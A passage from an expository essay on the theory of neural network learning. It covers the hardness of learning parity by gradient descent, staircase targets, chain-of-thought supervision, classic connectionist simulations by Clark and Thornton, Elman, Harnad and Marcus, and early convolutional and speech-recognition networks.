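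With 30 bits, there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) subsets the network might have to find. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, even if the subsets differ by a single bit. A guess that is right about 29 of the 30 bits therefore scores 50 percent, the same as a guess that is right about none. Gradient descent relies on the error falling as the guess gets closer, which doesn't happen here.

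Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Write the answers as +1 and −1. With squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on the target is the average, over all inputs, of the correct answer times the slope of the network's output with respect to each weight. That average measures how well the slope correlates with the target. But a single function can't correlate strongly with a great many targets that are uncorrelated with one another. The squares of its correlations add up to at most its own average squared size, G². Spread over 2ᵈ possible targets, that gives

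variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / 2ᵈ.

For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no more than G/32,768. For 100 bits it is about G/10¹⁵, far below the rounding error of the arithmetic usually used for training. The bound holds for any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help unless G becomes enormous.

A related, older result comes from statistical query learning, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1998. In this model, the learner never sees individual examples. It can only request the average of some quantity over all the data, and it gets the answer to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on the average error fits this description fairly well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that one query can effectively test at most about 1/τ² parities, or 10,000 with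 a tolerance of 0.01. Testing all the parities on 30 bits would then take at least 107,000 queries, which a computer can manage easily, but testing all those on 100 bits would take more than 10²⁶.

### The answer is in the examples

It would be easy to conclude that the examples don't contain enough information. They do, and a method from school algebra extracts it. Suppose the answer is the parity of some unknown subset of three bits. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the bits that count and 0 for the others, and do all addition so that 1 + 1 = 0. Three labelled examples then give three equations:

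| Example | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the top and bottom equations gives s₃ = 1. The middle one then gives s₂ = 0, and the top one gives s₁ = 1, so the answer is the parity of the first and third bits. This method is called Gaussian elimination. For 30 bits, 40 random examples identify the right subset with a probability above 99.9 percent. A computer can solve the equations in a moment, but a network can train on the same kind of data indefinitely without learning anything.

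Elimination combines individual examples with one another, while gradient descent averages over them and so loses the information needed to learn parity. A theorem about parity also makes Minsky's worry about memory precise. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) recounts Ran Raz's 2017 proof that any parity learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits needs exponentially many examples. To avoid this, a learner needs roughly enough memory to store n examples of n bits each, or about n² bits. Most modern networks have ample memory for that, so the theorem doesn't explain why they fail.

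Elimination, however, can't tolerate mistakes in the labels. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives the error rate for data in which a quarter of the labels are wrong. A sum of s such labels is wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)ˢ⁺¹, which is 25 percent for one label and 49.95 percent for ten, and elimination on long strings adds up more than ten. The best method in that paper copes with noise but takes 2 to the power of roughly n/log n steps, which is only a little better than trying every subset. Averaging fails at parity but is very good at extracting many weak, unreliable cues, which is how the original argument described sensory input.

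### How much the gradient bounds prove

A faint gradient signal does not quite prove that a network cannot learn parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that, with the right algorithm, one can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon even showed that a network can learn any parity by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch, if the network and its starting weights are designed so that training carries out Gaussian elimination. Such a network has no practical use, but it shows that the limit applies to ordinary networks and not to everything that learns by gradients.

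There is a second gap. The counting argument depends on not knowing which of 2ⁿ parities is the right one. If the task is always the parity of all the bits, only one candidate remains, and the argument no longer applies. Ordinary networks fail at that task too. (A recurrent network, which takes in the bits one at a time and can carry a running result, is able to learn it.)

Shoshani and Shamir closed part of this gap for networks with one hidden layer, random starting weights and a little random noise added at each step. The signal that reaches a hidden unit depends on the correlation between whether the unit is on and the parity. If all the unit's weights are equal, so that it takes a majority vote of the bits, this correlation shrinks slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of bits. With random weights, it nearly always shrinks exponentially. The network's weights therefore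 change at random, and training would need exponentially many steps to make progress.

The constants in the proof are loose. For the full parity, the narrowest network that can express it, noise with a variance of 1, and 1,000 training steps, the theorem guarantees failure only from about 1,700 bits, while people see networks fail at 30. The theorem probably identifies the right cause, but it doesn't cover the failures that prompted the question.

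### Targets that come in stages

Parity is easier to learn when it depends on only a few of the inputs. If the answer is the parity of 3 bits out of 100, there are 161,700 possible subsets, and about 18 examples hold enough information to pick one out. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that statistical query methods can do little better than go through nearly all the subsets. Searching 161,700 subsets is feasible, though, and ordinary networks do learn parities of this sort. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of gradient learners, the network must start with enough varied hidden units, and that the number needed grows with the number of possible subsets. With too few, different targets all produce gradients of zero, and the learner makes no progress towards any of them.

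Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, asked what else about a target determines how long a network takes to learn it. If each input z is coded as +1 or −1, the parity of several inputs is just their product. They compared two targets that depend on the same four inputs, hidden among d:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The second function, the staircase, looks more complicated but is far easier to learn. Its first term lets the network pick out z₁ alone, as in any type-1 problem. Once some hidden units respond to z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives them a direct cue to z₂, and each later term reveals the next input in the same way. The network can learn the bare product only by picking out all four inputs at once. With d inputs, the staircase takes about d training steps and the product about d³, or roughly a hundred steps versus a million when d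 is 100.

Abbe and colleagues measure this with a quantity called the leap. They order the products in the target so that the largest number of new inputs any one product adds is as small as possible. That number is the leap. In z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the three terms add one, two and four new inputs, so the leap is 4. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as d to the power of the leap minus one, or as d itself when the leap is 1. A product of four inputs takes about d³ steps to learn, but adding the product of two of them to the target cuts that to about d.

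In one simulation, they trained a network with 300 hidden units on a target whose four terms were products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 inputs. The error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly once for each term. They proved the conjecture only for a restricted class of targets, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution and a two-layer network trained in a specially arranged way. The general conjecture, which concerns targets that depend on a small, fixed number of inputs, remains unproven.

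This is close to Clark and Thornton's idea, but more precise. Learning something simpler first helps when it reduces the number of new inputs the learner must combine at once. But the target has to contain the easier terms. A plain odd-or-even label doesn't, and longer training won't add them. Researchers commonly suppose that natural data have this sort of layered structure and that it accounts for much of deep learning's success. That is reasonable, but the theorem assumes the structure and doesn't show that natural data have it.

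### Supplying the steps

If the target has no easy terms, a teacher can add some. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with sets of k small images, each containing a straight line that sloped up or down. The correct answer for each set was the parity of the number of lines sloping down. One network received only that answer during training, while another also received the direction of each line. The second learned much faster, and the gap widened with k until the first made no progress at all, even with 20,000 training steps compared with 2,500 for the second. Judging the slope of a line is an easy perceptual task, but the first network struggled because its only feedback on each line was mixed with feedback on all the others. The difficulty of the abstract part of the task therefore left the network with too little information to learn the perceptual part.

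Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that training on intermediate steps can be enough to make a hard task learnable. The task was to compute the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. They split it into a tree of steps that first computes the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then the parity of each pair of those results, and so on up to the answer. In training, the network receives the correct results of the earlier steps and learns to produce the next one. At test time it must use its own earlier results, so errors can build up. But the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so 31 steps that each fail once in a thousand times give a wrong answer at most 3.1 percent of the time. With these steps, the number of examples and training updates needed grows only as a power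 of the number of bits, whereas gradient descent on the full data without them needs exponentially many updates.

Wies and colleagues also trained transformers on the task. With 32 bits, a transformer without intermediate steps had learned nothing after more than two million updates, while one with the steps learned the task easily.

They then extended the proof to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as some power of the input's length. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function, and the teacher can give each gate's output as a step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't be learned efficiently from inputs and final answers alone, whether by a neural network, a symbolic program or a person. So a network's failure to learn a rule from such examples needn't be a defect of neural networks.

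Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, showed that a one-layer transformer given the correct intermediate steps can learn the parity of a subset of bits in a single update of its weights. At the start, it gives equal weight to all earlier positions. The gradient for each step contains a term for every pair of those positions, which measures whether the product of the pair matches the correct result. The right pair matches every time, while the terms for the other pairs average out to nearly zero, so the update strengthens the connections to the two positions in the right pair. With 64 bits of which 32 count, there are 4,371 possible pairs at the last step, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets for a network trained without the steps.

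In their experiments on that task, the network trained only on final answers settled on an output near zero, halfway between the two possible answers. Training the network to generate the whole chain itself, with every step corrected, wasn't enough either, because early errors spoiled the later steps. The network succeeded when it received the correct earlier steps during training, or when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were working.

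Kim and Suzuki gave the transformer a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so it had to learn which bits to combine but not how to compute XOR. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) relies on something similar, a unit whose output zigzags between 0 and 1 at successive whole numbers. These theorems are about finding the right inputs to a known operation, which is only part of learning a rule.

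Several recent results reduce what the teacher has to provide. *Learning through Internalization* gradually shortens the chain of supervised steps during training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can absorb the steps into its layers, so that a five-layer network ends up computing the parity of 32 bits in one pass, without writing out the steps.

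In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the teacher arranges the examples but doesn't label the steps. At first one bit varies, then two, then three, with the rest held fixed. After each phase, the network's internal state becomes an extra input to the next, so the network only has to combine one new bit with a result it already has. The method combines Clark and Thornton's advice to start with simple cases with a way to keep what the network learned from them. The proof covers the parity of all the bits, taken in order. In experiments on hidden subsets, the method did substantially better than arranging the examples alone.

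*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) starts from a mixture of training sequences, some with only the bits and the answer and others with the running parity as well. When the longer sequences are rare, a transformer trained to imitate the mixture usually leaves out the running parity and guesses the answer. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever was rewarded, then favours the longer sequences because only they reliably end in the right answer. The network still needs to have seen some worked examples.

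*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives guarantees on how well a transformer will perform on new strings. For parity, the guarantee is much stronger with intermediate steps than without them. A transformer can still perform well when the guarantee is weak, so this result supports the view that intermediate steps help transformers learn parity but does not prove it.

In all these cases the learner got more than questions and answers, but most of what it got was still examples. The argument of 1988–92 assumed that examples of an abstract task show only its inputs and final answers. A textbook with worked solutions, or a page of someone's arithmetic, also shows the intermediate steps.

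### From parity to natural tasks

Most of these theorems are about the worst case, so applying them to natural tasks takes care. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that any family of networks rich enough to express parity contains targets that gradient descent can't learn in a reasonable time. Most of the other targets may be easy. The family also includes networks that recognise faces and digits, so such a theorem can't explain why networks do well at one sort of task and badly at another.

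The theorems also assume that every input is equally likely, and their results depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose each of three bits is 1 only a tenth of the time. The probability of "odd" is then about 24 percent overall, but 82 percent if the first bit is 1 and 18 percent if it is 0. Parity of three bits has become a type-1 problem, though the rule is the same. With 30 such bits, knowing the first bit tells a learner almost nothing, because the two probabilities are 50.08 and 49.92 percent. Photographs and sentences are very far from random strings, and their departures from randomness may give a learner useful clues that the theorems leave out, as well as misleading ones.

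Nor does difficulty in this sense line up with abstraction. Take pairs of ten-bit items, half of them identical pairs, and ask whether the two items are the same. No single bit helps. But if the first bit of one item matches the first bit of the other, the chance that the items are the same rises from a half to two-thirds, and if those bits differ it falls to zero. The learner needs ten comparisons of two bits each, and each comparison is useful as soon as it is found. By the standards of parity this is an easy problem. (A learner that has found all ten comparisons still can't handle an eleventh bit, which is Chater's point about identity again.)

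Parity also arises in vision. A point lies inside a closed curve if a straight line from it to the edge of the picture crosses the curve an odd number of times. People can often tell at a glance whether a point is inside a simple curve, but they have to trace a convoluted one.

Applying the theory to a real task requires knowing how the inputs are distributed and whether any part of the answer can be learned early. For parity, both are known by definition. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or arguments, so nobody can calculate the leap of recognising a cat or following a proof.

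## Simulations with small networks

When Clark and Thornton published their paper in 1997, most of the experimental evidence came from networks with a few dozen units, trained on tasks small enough to list every case. A single success in such an experiment refutes the claim that a certain kind of network can't do a task, but a failure proves much less, because the network might have succeeded with a different learning rate or a hundred more units. A failure becomes informative when someone can explain why those changes wouldn't help, which is often possible for a network with four inputs.

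### One missing string

Clark and Thornton trained ordinary backpropagation networks to compute the parity of four bits, using 15 of the 16 possible strings, and then tested them on the sixteenth. The networks had between 3 and 80 hidden units, and at each size Clark and Thornton collected ten runs in which the network learned its training strings. All of these networks got the sixteenth string wrong.

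Random guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time. The networks were wrong every time, so they had learned something definite other than parity from the 15 strings.

In *Constraining Solution Space to Improve Generalization*, a commentary on Clark and Thornton's paper, Bullinaria got the same result without training. Bullinaria repeatedly set the 25 weights of a network with four hidden units at random, and kept any network that got 15 of the strings right. It took 11.8 billion attempts to find 20 such networks, and all 20 were wrong about the missing string. Gradient descent therefore can't be the cause, since nearly all the weight settings that fit the 15 strings seem to give the wrong answer for the other one.

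The reason is that changing one bit of a string always changes its parity, so the four strings that differ from the missing string by one bit all have the opposite answer. Each hidden unit divides the strings with a flat boundary, and a boundary placed at random will probably leave the missing string on the same side as those four.

Bullinaria then repeated the search but required each hidden unit to give the same weight to all four inputs. This cut the adjustable numbers to 13, and 16.3 million attempts were enough to find 20 solutions. All of them generalised correctly. A hidden unit with equal weights responds only to how many ones the string contains, so a network that has learned 1011, 1101 and 1110 must give the same answer for 0111.

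Bullinaria describes this as a guarantee, but it has two exceptions. No other string has as few ones as 0000 or as many as 1111, so if either is missing, the symmetry alone doesn't determine the answer.

Equal weights are also a large hint, because they build in the assumption that the order of the bits doesn't matter. Bullinaria defended them by arguing that a learner could start by assuming as much symmetry as possible and drop each assumption when the data contradicted it. This strategy is general and doesn't require knowledge of parity. Bullinaria acknowledged that the restriction could be called a disguised recoding, but then constraints would form a continuous range, and Clark and Thornton's distinction between type-1 and type-2 problems would become rather fuzzy.

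Another problem with the four-bit test is that 15 examples are too few to determine the network's 25 adjustable numbers, so it isn't surprising that the network learns some other rule. Bullinaria thought six bits would have been more convincing. The equivalent network for six bits has 49 adjustable numbers and would be trained on 63 strings, though networks that small are very hard to train.

Berkeley (1997), in *A Strategy for Handling Type-2 Problems*, changed the units instead. The usual unit responds more strongly as its total input increases. Berkeley used value units, which Michael Dawson and Don Schopflocher had designed to respond most strongly at a particular total and less strongly above or below it. A single value unit can compute XOR if both weights are 1 and the peak is at a total of 1.

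Four-bit parity takes one hidden value unit and one output value unit. If the inputs have weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1, their weighted sum lies between −2 and 2 and is odd exactly when the string has an odd number of ones. A hidden unit that peaks at zero responds strongly to a sum of 0, moderately to 1 or −1, and hardly at all to 2 or −2. An output unit that peaks at the moderate level therefore turns on only when the number of ones is odd.

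Berkeley trained networks of this size 11 times for each choice of missing string, or 176 times in all. Of these, 97 learned the training strings, and 63 percent of the 97 also got the missing string right. This refutes any claim that networks in general must fail the test, but more than a third of the networks that learned the training strings still failed on the new one. The bump-shaped response also suits parity very well, though Berkeley argued that it wasn't a device for this one problem because the same unit could be useful for many relational tasks.

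### A robot that has to judge size

Clark and Thornton's other main simulation used a task closer to something an animal might do than computing parity. A simulated robot had to approach small objects and keep away from large ones. Its input was seven readings, each showing how close the nearest object was along one line of sight. Clark and Thornton tried several learning methods, including some that build decision trees instead of networks, and measured how often the robot approached small objects and how often it approached large ones. None of the methods produced a robot that reliably approached the small objects and avoided the large ones.

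A few made-up cases show the difficulty. Suppose the lines of sight are 15 degrees apart and the object is straight ahead.

| Width of object | Distance | Lines blocked | Lines blocked × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 20 cm | 3 | 60 |
| 20 cm | 60 cm | 1 | 60 |
| 60 cm | 20 cm | 7 | 140 |
| 60 cm | 60 cm | 3 | 180 |

Three blocked lines may mean a small object nearby or a large one further away, and an object 20 cm away may also be either size. But the product in the last column separates small objects from large ones. Clark and Thornton described it as the ratio of apparent width to apparent closeness, which is equivalent because closeness is the inverse of distance. If a person computes this ratio and supplies it as an input, the learner only has to find a cut-off point.

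The result fits the division between type-1 and type-2 problems better than one between perception and abstraction. Most people would count judging an object's size as perception, but the answer in this task depends on a relation between readings, and some of the methods that failed weren't networks.

But it is weaker evidence than the parity result. The ratio changes smoothly, so a nearly correct recoding gives nearly correct answers, and gradient descent has a slope to follow. I expect a larger network with more examples to do much better, but the parity theorems don't establish whether it would.

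### Learning grammar in stages

Minsky had argued that networks lack the memory to keep track of a sentence while they process a clause inside it. Jeffrey Elman built a network with a simple memory and trained it to predict the next word in sentences with such clauses. After each word, the network copies the activity of its hidden units to a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden units along with the next word. In a sentence such as "the boy who chases dogs runs", the verb "runs" has to agree with "boy", even though "dogs" is right next to it.

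Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, reported that the network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start with its memory intact. It succeeded when training began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full range when its memory was short at first and then grew. Elman controlled the memory by wiping the context units every few words and then lengthening the interval. The conference version, *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, treats growing memory as more realistic than graded sentences, since children's memory grows while they learn to talk.

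With a short memory, the network can learn agreement only between words that are close together. Once it has codes for singular and plural, it can carry them across a longer clause. A staircase target offers the same benefit, since each term the network learns helps it find the next.

Bullinaria thought the experiment was a poor example of generalisation, because the network that started with a full memory couldn't even learn its training sentences. Marcus (1998) objected in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, as the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley had earlier, that it is hard to know how much the successful network had generalised rather than memorised, because Elman generated the test sentences in the same way as the training sentences.

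The need to start small also turned out to be doubtful. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut examined it in a 1997 conference paper, *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, and a longer article in 1999. In the 1999 simulations, recurrent networks learned similar artificial languages without simplified sentences or a limited memory. When Rohde and Plaut made the languages more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small made learning worse.

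This doesn't conflict with the theorems on staged learning. A collection of sentences with relative clauses also contains many short sentences in which the subject is next to its verb, so a network can learn the easy cases by itself, which it can't do with parity. But the disagreement is a good reason to be cautious about failures in small networks. For several years, people cited Elman's result as evidence about how children learn, but it may have depended largely on how Elman set up the training.

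### Sorting lines and naming shapes

Harnad had proposed using networks to sort sensory inputs into named categories, and he later tested the idea on very simple inputs. After people learn to sort things into categories, they often see members of the same category as more alike, and members of different categories as less alike, than before. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, looked for the same effect in networks with three hidden units.

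Harnad and colleagues trained a network on 12 lines of different lengths. The network first learned to reproduce each line, and then also learned to label the lines short, medium or long. They compared the hidden units' codes for the lines before and after it learned the labels. Almost without exception, the codes for lines in the same category had moved closer together and those for lines in different categories had moved further apart.

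Learning to reproduce the lines pushes their codes apart, because the output layer has to distinguish every line from every other. Labeling them requires flat boundaries between the three groups, so some codes have to move, and the training rule pushes hardest on those nearest a boundary.

The more revealing result concerns how the lines reached the network. In what Harnad and colleagues call place coding, each length has its own input unit. In thermometer coding, a longer line turns on more units:

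| Line | Place code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| Length 3 | 001000000000 | 111000000000 |
| Length 4 | 000100000000 | 111100000000 |

The movement of the codes appeared with both the thermometer and place codes, and with several blurred variants. Harnad and colleagues then taught the networks labels only for the lines at the ends of each category, such as 1 and 4, and tested them on the lines in between. The network with a blurred thermometer code labelled these correctly, but the network with the plain place code did not. Lengths 3 and 4 share three active units in the thermometer code but none in the place code, where 3 is no more like 4 than like 12.

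Sorting lines by length is one of the easiest perceptual tasks, since it needs only two cut-off points on a single scale. A network still failed to generalise on it when the input code did not preserve the order of the lengths. Its success with the thermometer code owes much to the person who chose that code, though a real sensory surface would provide something similar without anyone choosing it.

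Greco, Cangelosi and Harnad, in *A connectionist model for categorical perception and symbol grounding*, went a step further and tried to build a higher category out of names. They drew circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in 50 by 50 pixel images, at eight sizes and eight positions, and reduced each image to 49 overlapping patches that served as the network's retina. Six more input units stood for words. Ten networks, which differed in their random starting weights, went through three stages:

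1. The network sees a shape and produces the largest example of that shape.
2. It sees a shape and also produces its name.
3. It receives pairs of names without any picture, such as "circle" with "symmetric" or "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and learns to reproduce them.

(All four shapes are symmetric in the ordinary sense. Here the word really means that the shape is as tall as it is wide.)

The networks then received pictures alone. They produced the correct shape name 97 percent of the time and the correct higher name 92 percent of the time, though no picture had accompanied the word "symmetric". Control networks that skipped the second stage scored 15 and 63 percent, respectively. The word "symmetric" had become attached to the hidden code for "circle", and pictures of circles produced much the same code.

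Greco and colleagues report the control result inconsistently, saying in one place that none of the ten control networks succeeded and in another that 30 percent did. They suggest that the first stage had already brought circles and squares closer together, and the control networks did often confuse the two. Learning the names clearly helped, but part of the higher category may have existed before the network learned them.

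A network could also learn "symmetric" directly from labelled pictures. Greco and colleagues describe this route but didn't test it, so there are no figures to compare. It would require many correctly labelled pictures, and the network would have to find what circles and squares have in common at every size and position. The route through names takes only four pairings, because the network has already learned to recognise the shapes, but it teaches something narrower. A network that has learned only that circles and squares are symmetric has no basis for judging a regular hexagon, whereas one that had learned to compare height with width might get it right.

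This is also simpler than recognising a zebra from the description "horse with stripes", where the network would have to combine two names that apply to the same animal. Here it only had to group four familiar names into two pairs.

### Copying a digit that was always zero

People readily apply some relations to things they have never encountered. Asked to complete the sentence "a blicket is a ...", most people would say "blicket". Marcus argued that the standard networks of the time could not learn to do this because of the equations used to train them.

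The main experiment used networks with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, which had to copy a string of ten binary digits. Networks trained on all 1,024 strings learned the task easily. Marcus then trained networks only on even numbers, which end in 0 when written in binary. For the string 1111111111, they gave 1111111110. In informal tests, adults who saw a five-digit version consistently copied the final 1. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples didn't help the networks.

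Backpropagation changes the weight from unit i to unit j by η · δⱼ · oᵢ, where η is the learning rate, δⱼ is the error signal at unit j, and oᵢ is the output of unit i. The last input unit was off in every training example, so its output was always zero and the weights leading out of it kept their random starting values. The correct value of the last digit was always 0, so the last output unit learned to stay off. The other nine output units were learning to copy, but what they learned could not carry over to the tenth, because the change to one output unit's incoming weights doesn't depend on the correct values for the others.

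Marcus used this to distinguish generalisation inside the training space from generalisation outside it. A new input lies inside if every feature value in it has occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside if it contains a value that never occurred, such as a 1 in the last place. Clark and Thornton's missing string lies inside, since the other 15 strings include both a 0 and a 1 in every position. Whether networks generalise inside the training space depends on details such as the number of hidden units. The equations prevent networks of this type, with inputs coded this way, from generalising outside it.

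More training of the same kind doesn't help a network extend a pattern to new items. Marcus trained a recurrent network like Elman's on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", with one unit per word. Given "a blicket is a", with "blicket" a new word, the network either activated a familiar word such as "rose" or activated nothing strongly. By the same reasoning, a network that had learned the pattern for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. Training the network on the new item in another task isn't enough either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all ten digits, then trained it to reverse strings using only even digits. It didn't extend reversal to the odd digits.

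The network's answer is defensible. No training output ended in 1, so "the last digit is always 0" fits the data as well as "copy the input" does. Marcus accepted this and objected only that people choose the copying rule. The dispute is therefore about inductive bias. The proof assumes that the network adjusts each weight independently.

Under Bullinaria's symmetry restriction, that condition no longer holds. If every position in the copying task had to use the same weights, whatever the network learned about the first nine digits would apply to the tenth, and it would copy the final 1. Marcus could fairly reply that such a network has part of the rule built in, much as a computer's copy instruction treats all positions alike. Marcus never denied that networks could work this way, but disputed the claim that they can do without anything like such a rule.

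### The same relation in another code

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, kept the ordinary network and changed how the inputs were encoded. They agreed with Marcus that a network can't generalise to a new item if the item depends on an input unit that was always off during training, but they pointed out that this limit comes from the encoding. If each item is a list of random numbers, every input unit is active for every item, so a new item relies on weights that training has already adjusted.

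In Geiger and colleagues' simplest experiment, each item was a list of ten random numbers, and a network with one hidden layer had to judge whether two items were the same or different. None of the test items had appeared in training. The network did better than chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. These figures come from the best of many training settings, so they show that a network can learn the relation but give little evidence of how reliably it does.

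The relation is easy to compute in this form. For items a and b with two numbers each, four hidden units are enough. They compute a₁ − b₁, b₁ − a₁, a₂ − b₂ and b₂ − a₂, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Their sum is the total difference between the two items. For (0.3, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.8) it is 0.2, and for identical items it is always zero. The six-bit symmetry detector of 1986 cancelled matching inputs in a similar way.

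Marcus's networks had to produce the second of two matching items, which is harder than judging that two items are the same. Geiger and colleagues came closer to Marcus's task in another experiment, in which a recurrent network learned sequences of the form ABA, where the first item returns after a different one. The network produced a list of numbers rather than choosing from a fixed list of words, and they took the nearest item as its answer, so it could answer with items that were not in its training data. It learned the pattern and applied it to new items, but only after tens of thousands of training examples, counting repetitions. Infants and adults in comparable experiments usually hear between dozens and hundreds of examples.

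Geiger and colleagues also tested a relation between relations. The network saw two pairs of items and had to judge whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples to do this well. They then took a network that had learned only to tell whether two items were the same and used it three times, once on each pair and once on the two results. It beat chance with no further training and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. This supports Clark and Thornton's idea that learners solve hard problems by reusing what they learned on easy ones. However, the researchers decided where to reuse the network, so it didn't have to discover that the task had parts.

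These results bear on the three explanations for why a network might fail on new letters. Random numbers depict nothing, so the network's success can't come from a link to the senses. The network also had no built-in operation for comparing items. The overlap between the codes for old and new items did change, and the thermometer code and the place code differed in the same way. Marcus's proof still holds for the inputs it covers, but it no longer supports a general claim that ordinary networks can't learn sameness from examples.

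A defender of Marcus could say, I think rightly, that the new code has turned extrapolation into interpolation, since the test items come from the same range of numbers as the training items. This limits the result. The result also leaves open how a network would get a suitable code. Geiger and colleagues gave each item one fixed list of numbers, so two appearances of the same item matched exactly. But two photographs of the same apple differ in almost every pixel, and a network that starts from photographs has to learn which differences to ignore before it can compare the apples by subtracting one code from the other.

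## Networks trained on raw images and sound

Harnad wrote in 1990 that the power of connectionist learning remained to be tested. A group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had just tried it on handwritten digits from American zip codes. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network to identify the digits from 16-by-16-pixel images. Earlier systems had used features that people had designed, or first layers whose weights people had chosen. This network had to learn its own features and which differences between two handwritten 4s to ignore.

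### Convolution and pooling

If every unit had been connected to every pixel, the network would have had far too many weights to generalise from a few thousand digits. Le Cun and colleagues reduced the number of weights by designing the network around the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a useful feature may appear anywhere in an image.

A row of nine pixels can show how this works, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright. A unit subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, which gives 1 wherever dark changes to bright. Applying the same small set of weights at every position is called convolution, and the results form a feature map. In this example, negative results then become 0, and a step called pooling keeps the larger number in each successive pair.

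| Step | Bright bar at pixels 4–6 | Bright bar at pixels 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Right neighbour minus pixel | 0 0 1 0 0 −1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 −1 0 |
| Negatives set to 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Larger of each pair | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |

The bar has moved, but the final code is the same. If the bar moved one more pixel to the right, the code would become 0 0 1 0, so one round of pooling cancels out only small shifts. Networks repeat the two steps, and each round covers a larger part of the picture.

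People choose the size of the patch and require all positions to share weights, but training sets the values of those weights. Because the weights are shared, anything the network learns about an edge in one corner also applies in every other corner. Bullinaria's parity networks benefited from a stricter version of the same restriction.

The digit reader's first layer had four feature maps of 576 units, and each unit covered a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. All the units in a map shared 25 weights and a constant, so the whole layer had 104 adjustable numbers. Connecting every unit to every pixel with a separate weight would have required about 1.8 million. The next layer averaged each block of four neighbouring units (many later networks take the largest instead). Twelve more maps, another round of averaging and ten output units followed. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable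 numbers, three-quarters of them in the output layer.

After 30 passes through 9,840 training digits, the network misclassified 3.4 percent of the test digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, so its error rate on those was about 4.6 percent. Rejecting the 9 percent of handwritten digits that it classified with the least confidence lowered the error rate on the rest to 1 percent.

The pixels had been partly processed before they reached the network. Postal contractors had found the zip code on each envelope and separated the digits, and a program had scaled every digit to the same size. Le Cun and colleagues considered some of these steps very hard tasks in themselves, and traced about half the network's mistakes to badly separated digits.

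### Photographs and speech

For the next two decades, most programs for recognising objects in photographs still relied on hand-made features. One popular kind, SIFT, summarised the directions in which brightness changed around selected points, and a separate classifier learned from the summaries. An annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, supplied 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among a program's five best guesses. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network with 60 million weights. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the winning error rate was under 4 percent.

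Speech recognition went through a similar change. Older systems combined separately built parts, such as hand-designed sound features, models of individual speech sounds, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of likely word sequences. An end-to-end system trains one network to go from sound to text. This is difficult because a transcript doesn't show when each letter occurs. Graves and Jaitly (2014), in *Towards End-to-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a method that has the network output a letter or a blank at every time step. Merging repeats and then deleting blanks, shown here as dashes, turns "cc–aa–t" into "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct text, so nobody has to mark the timing.

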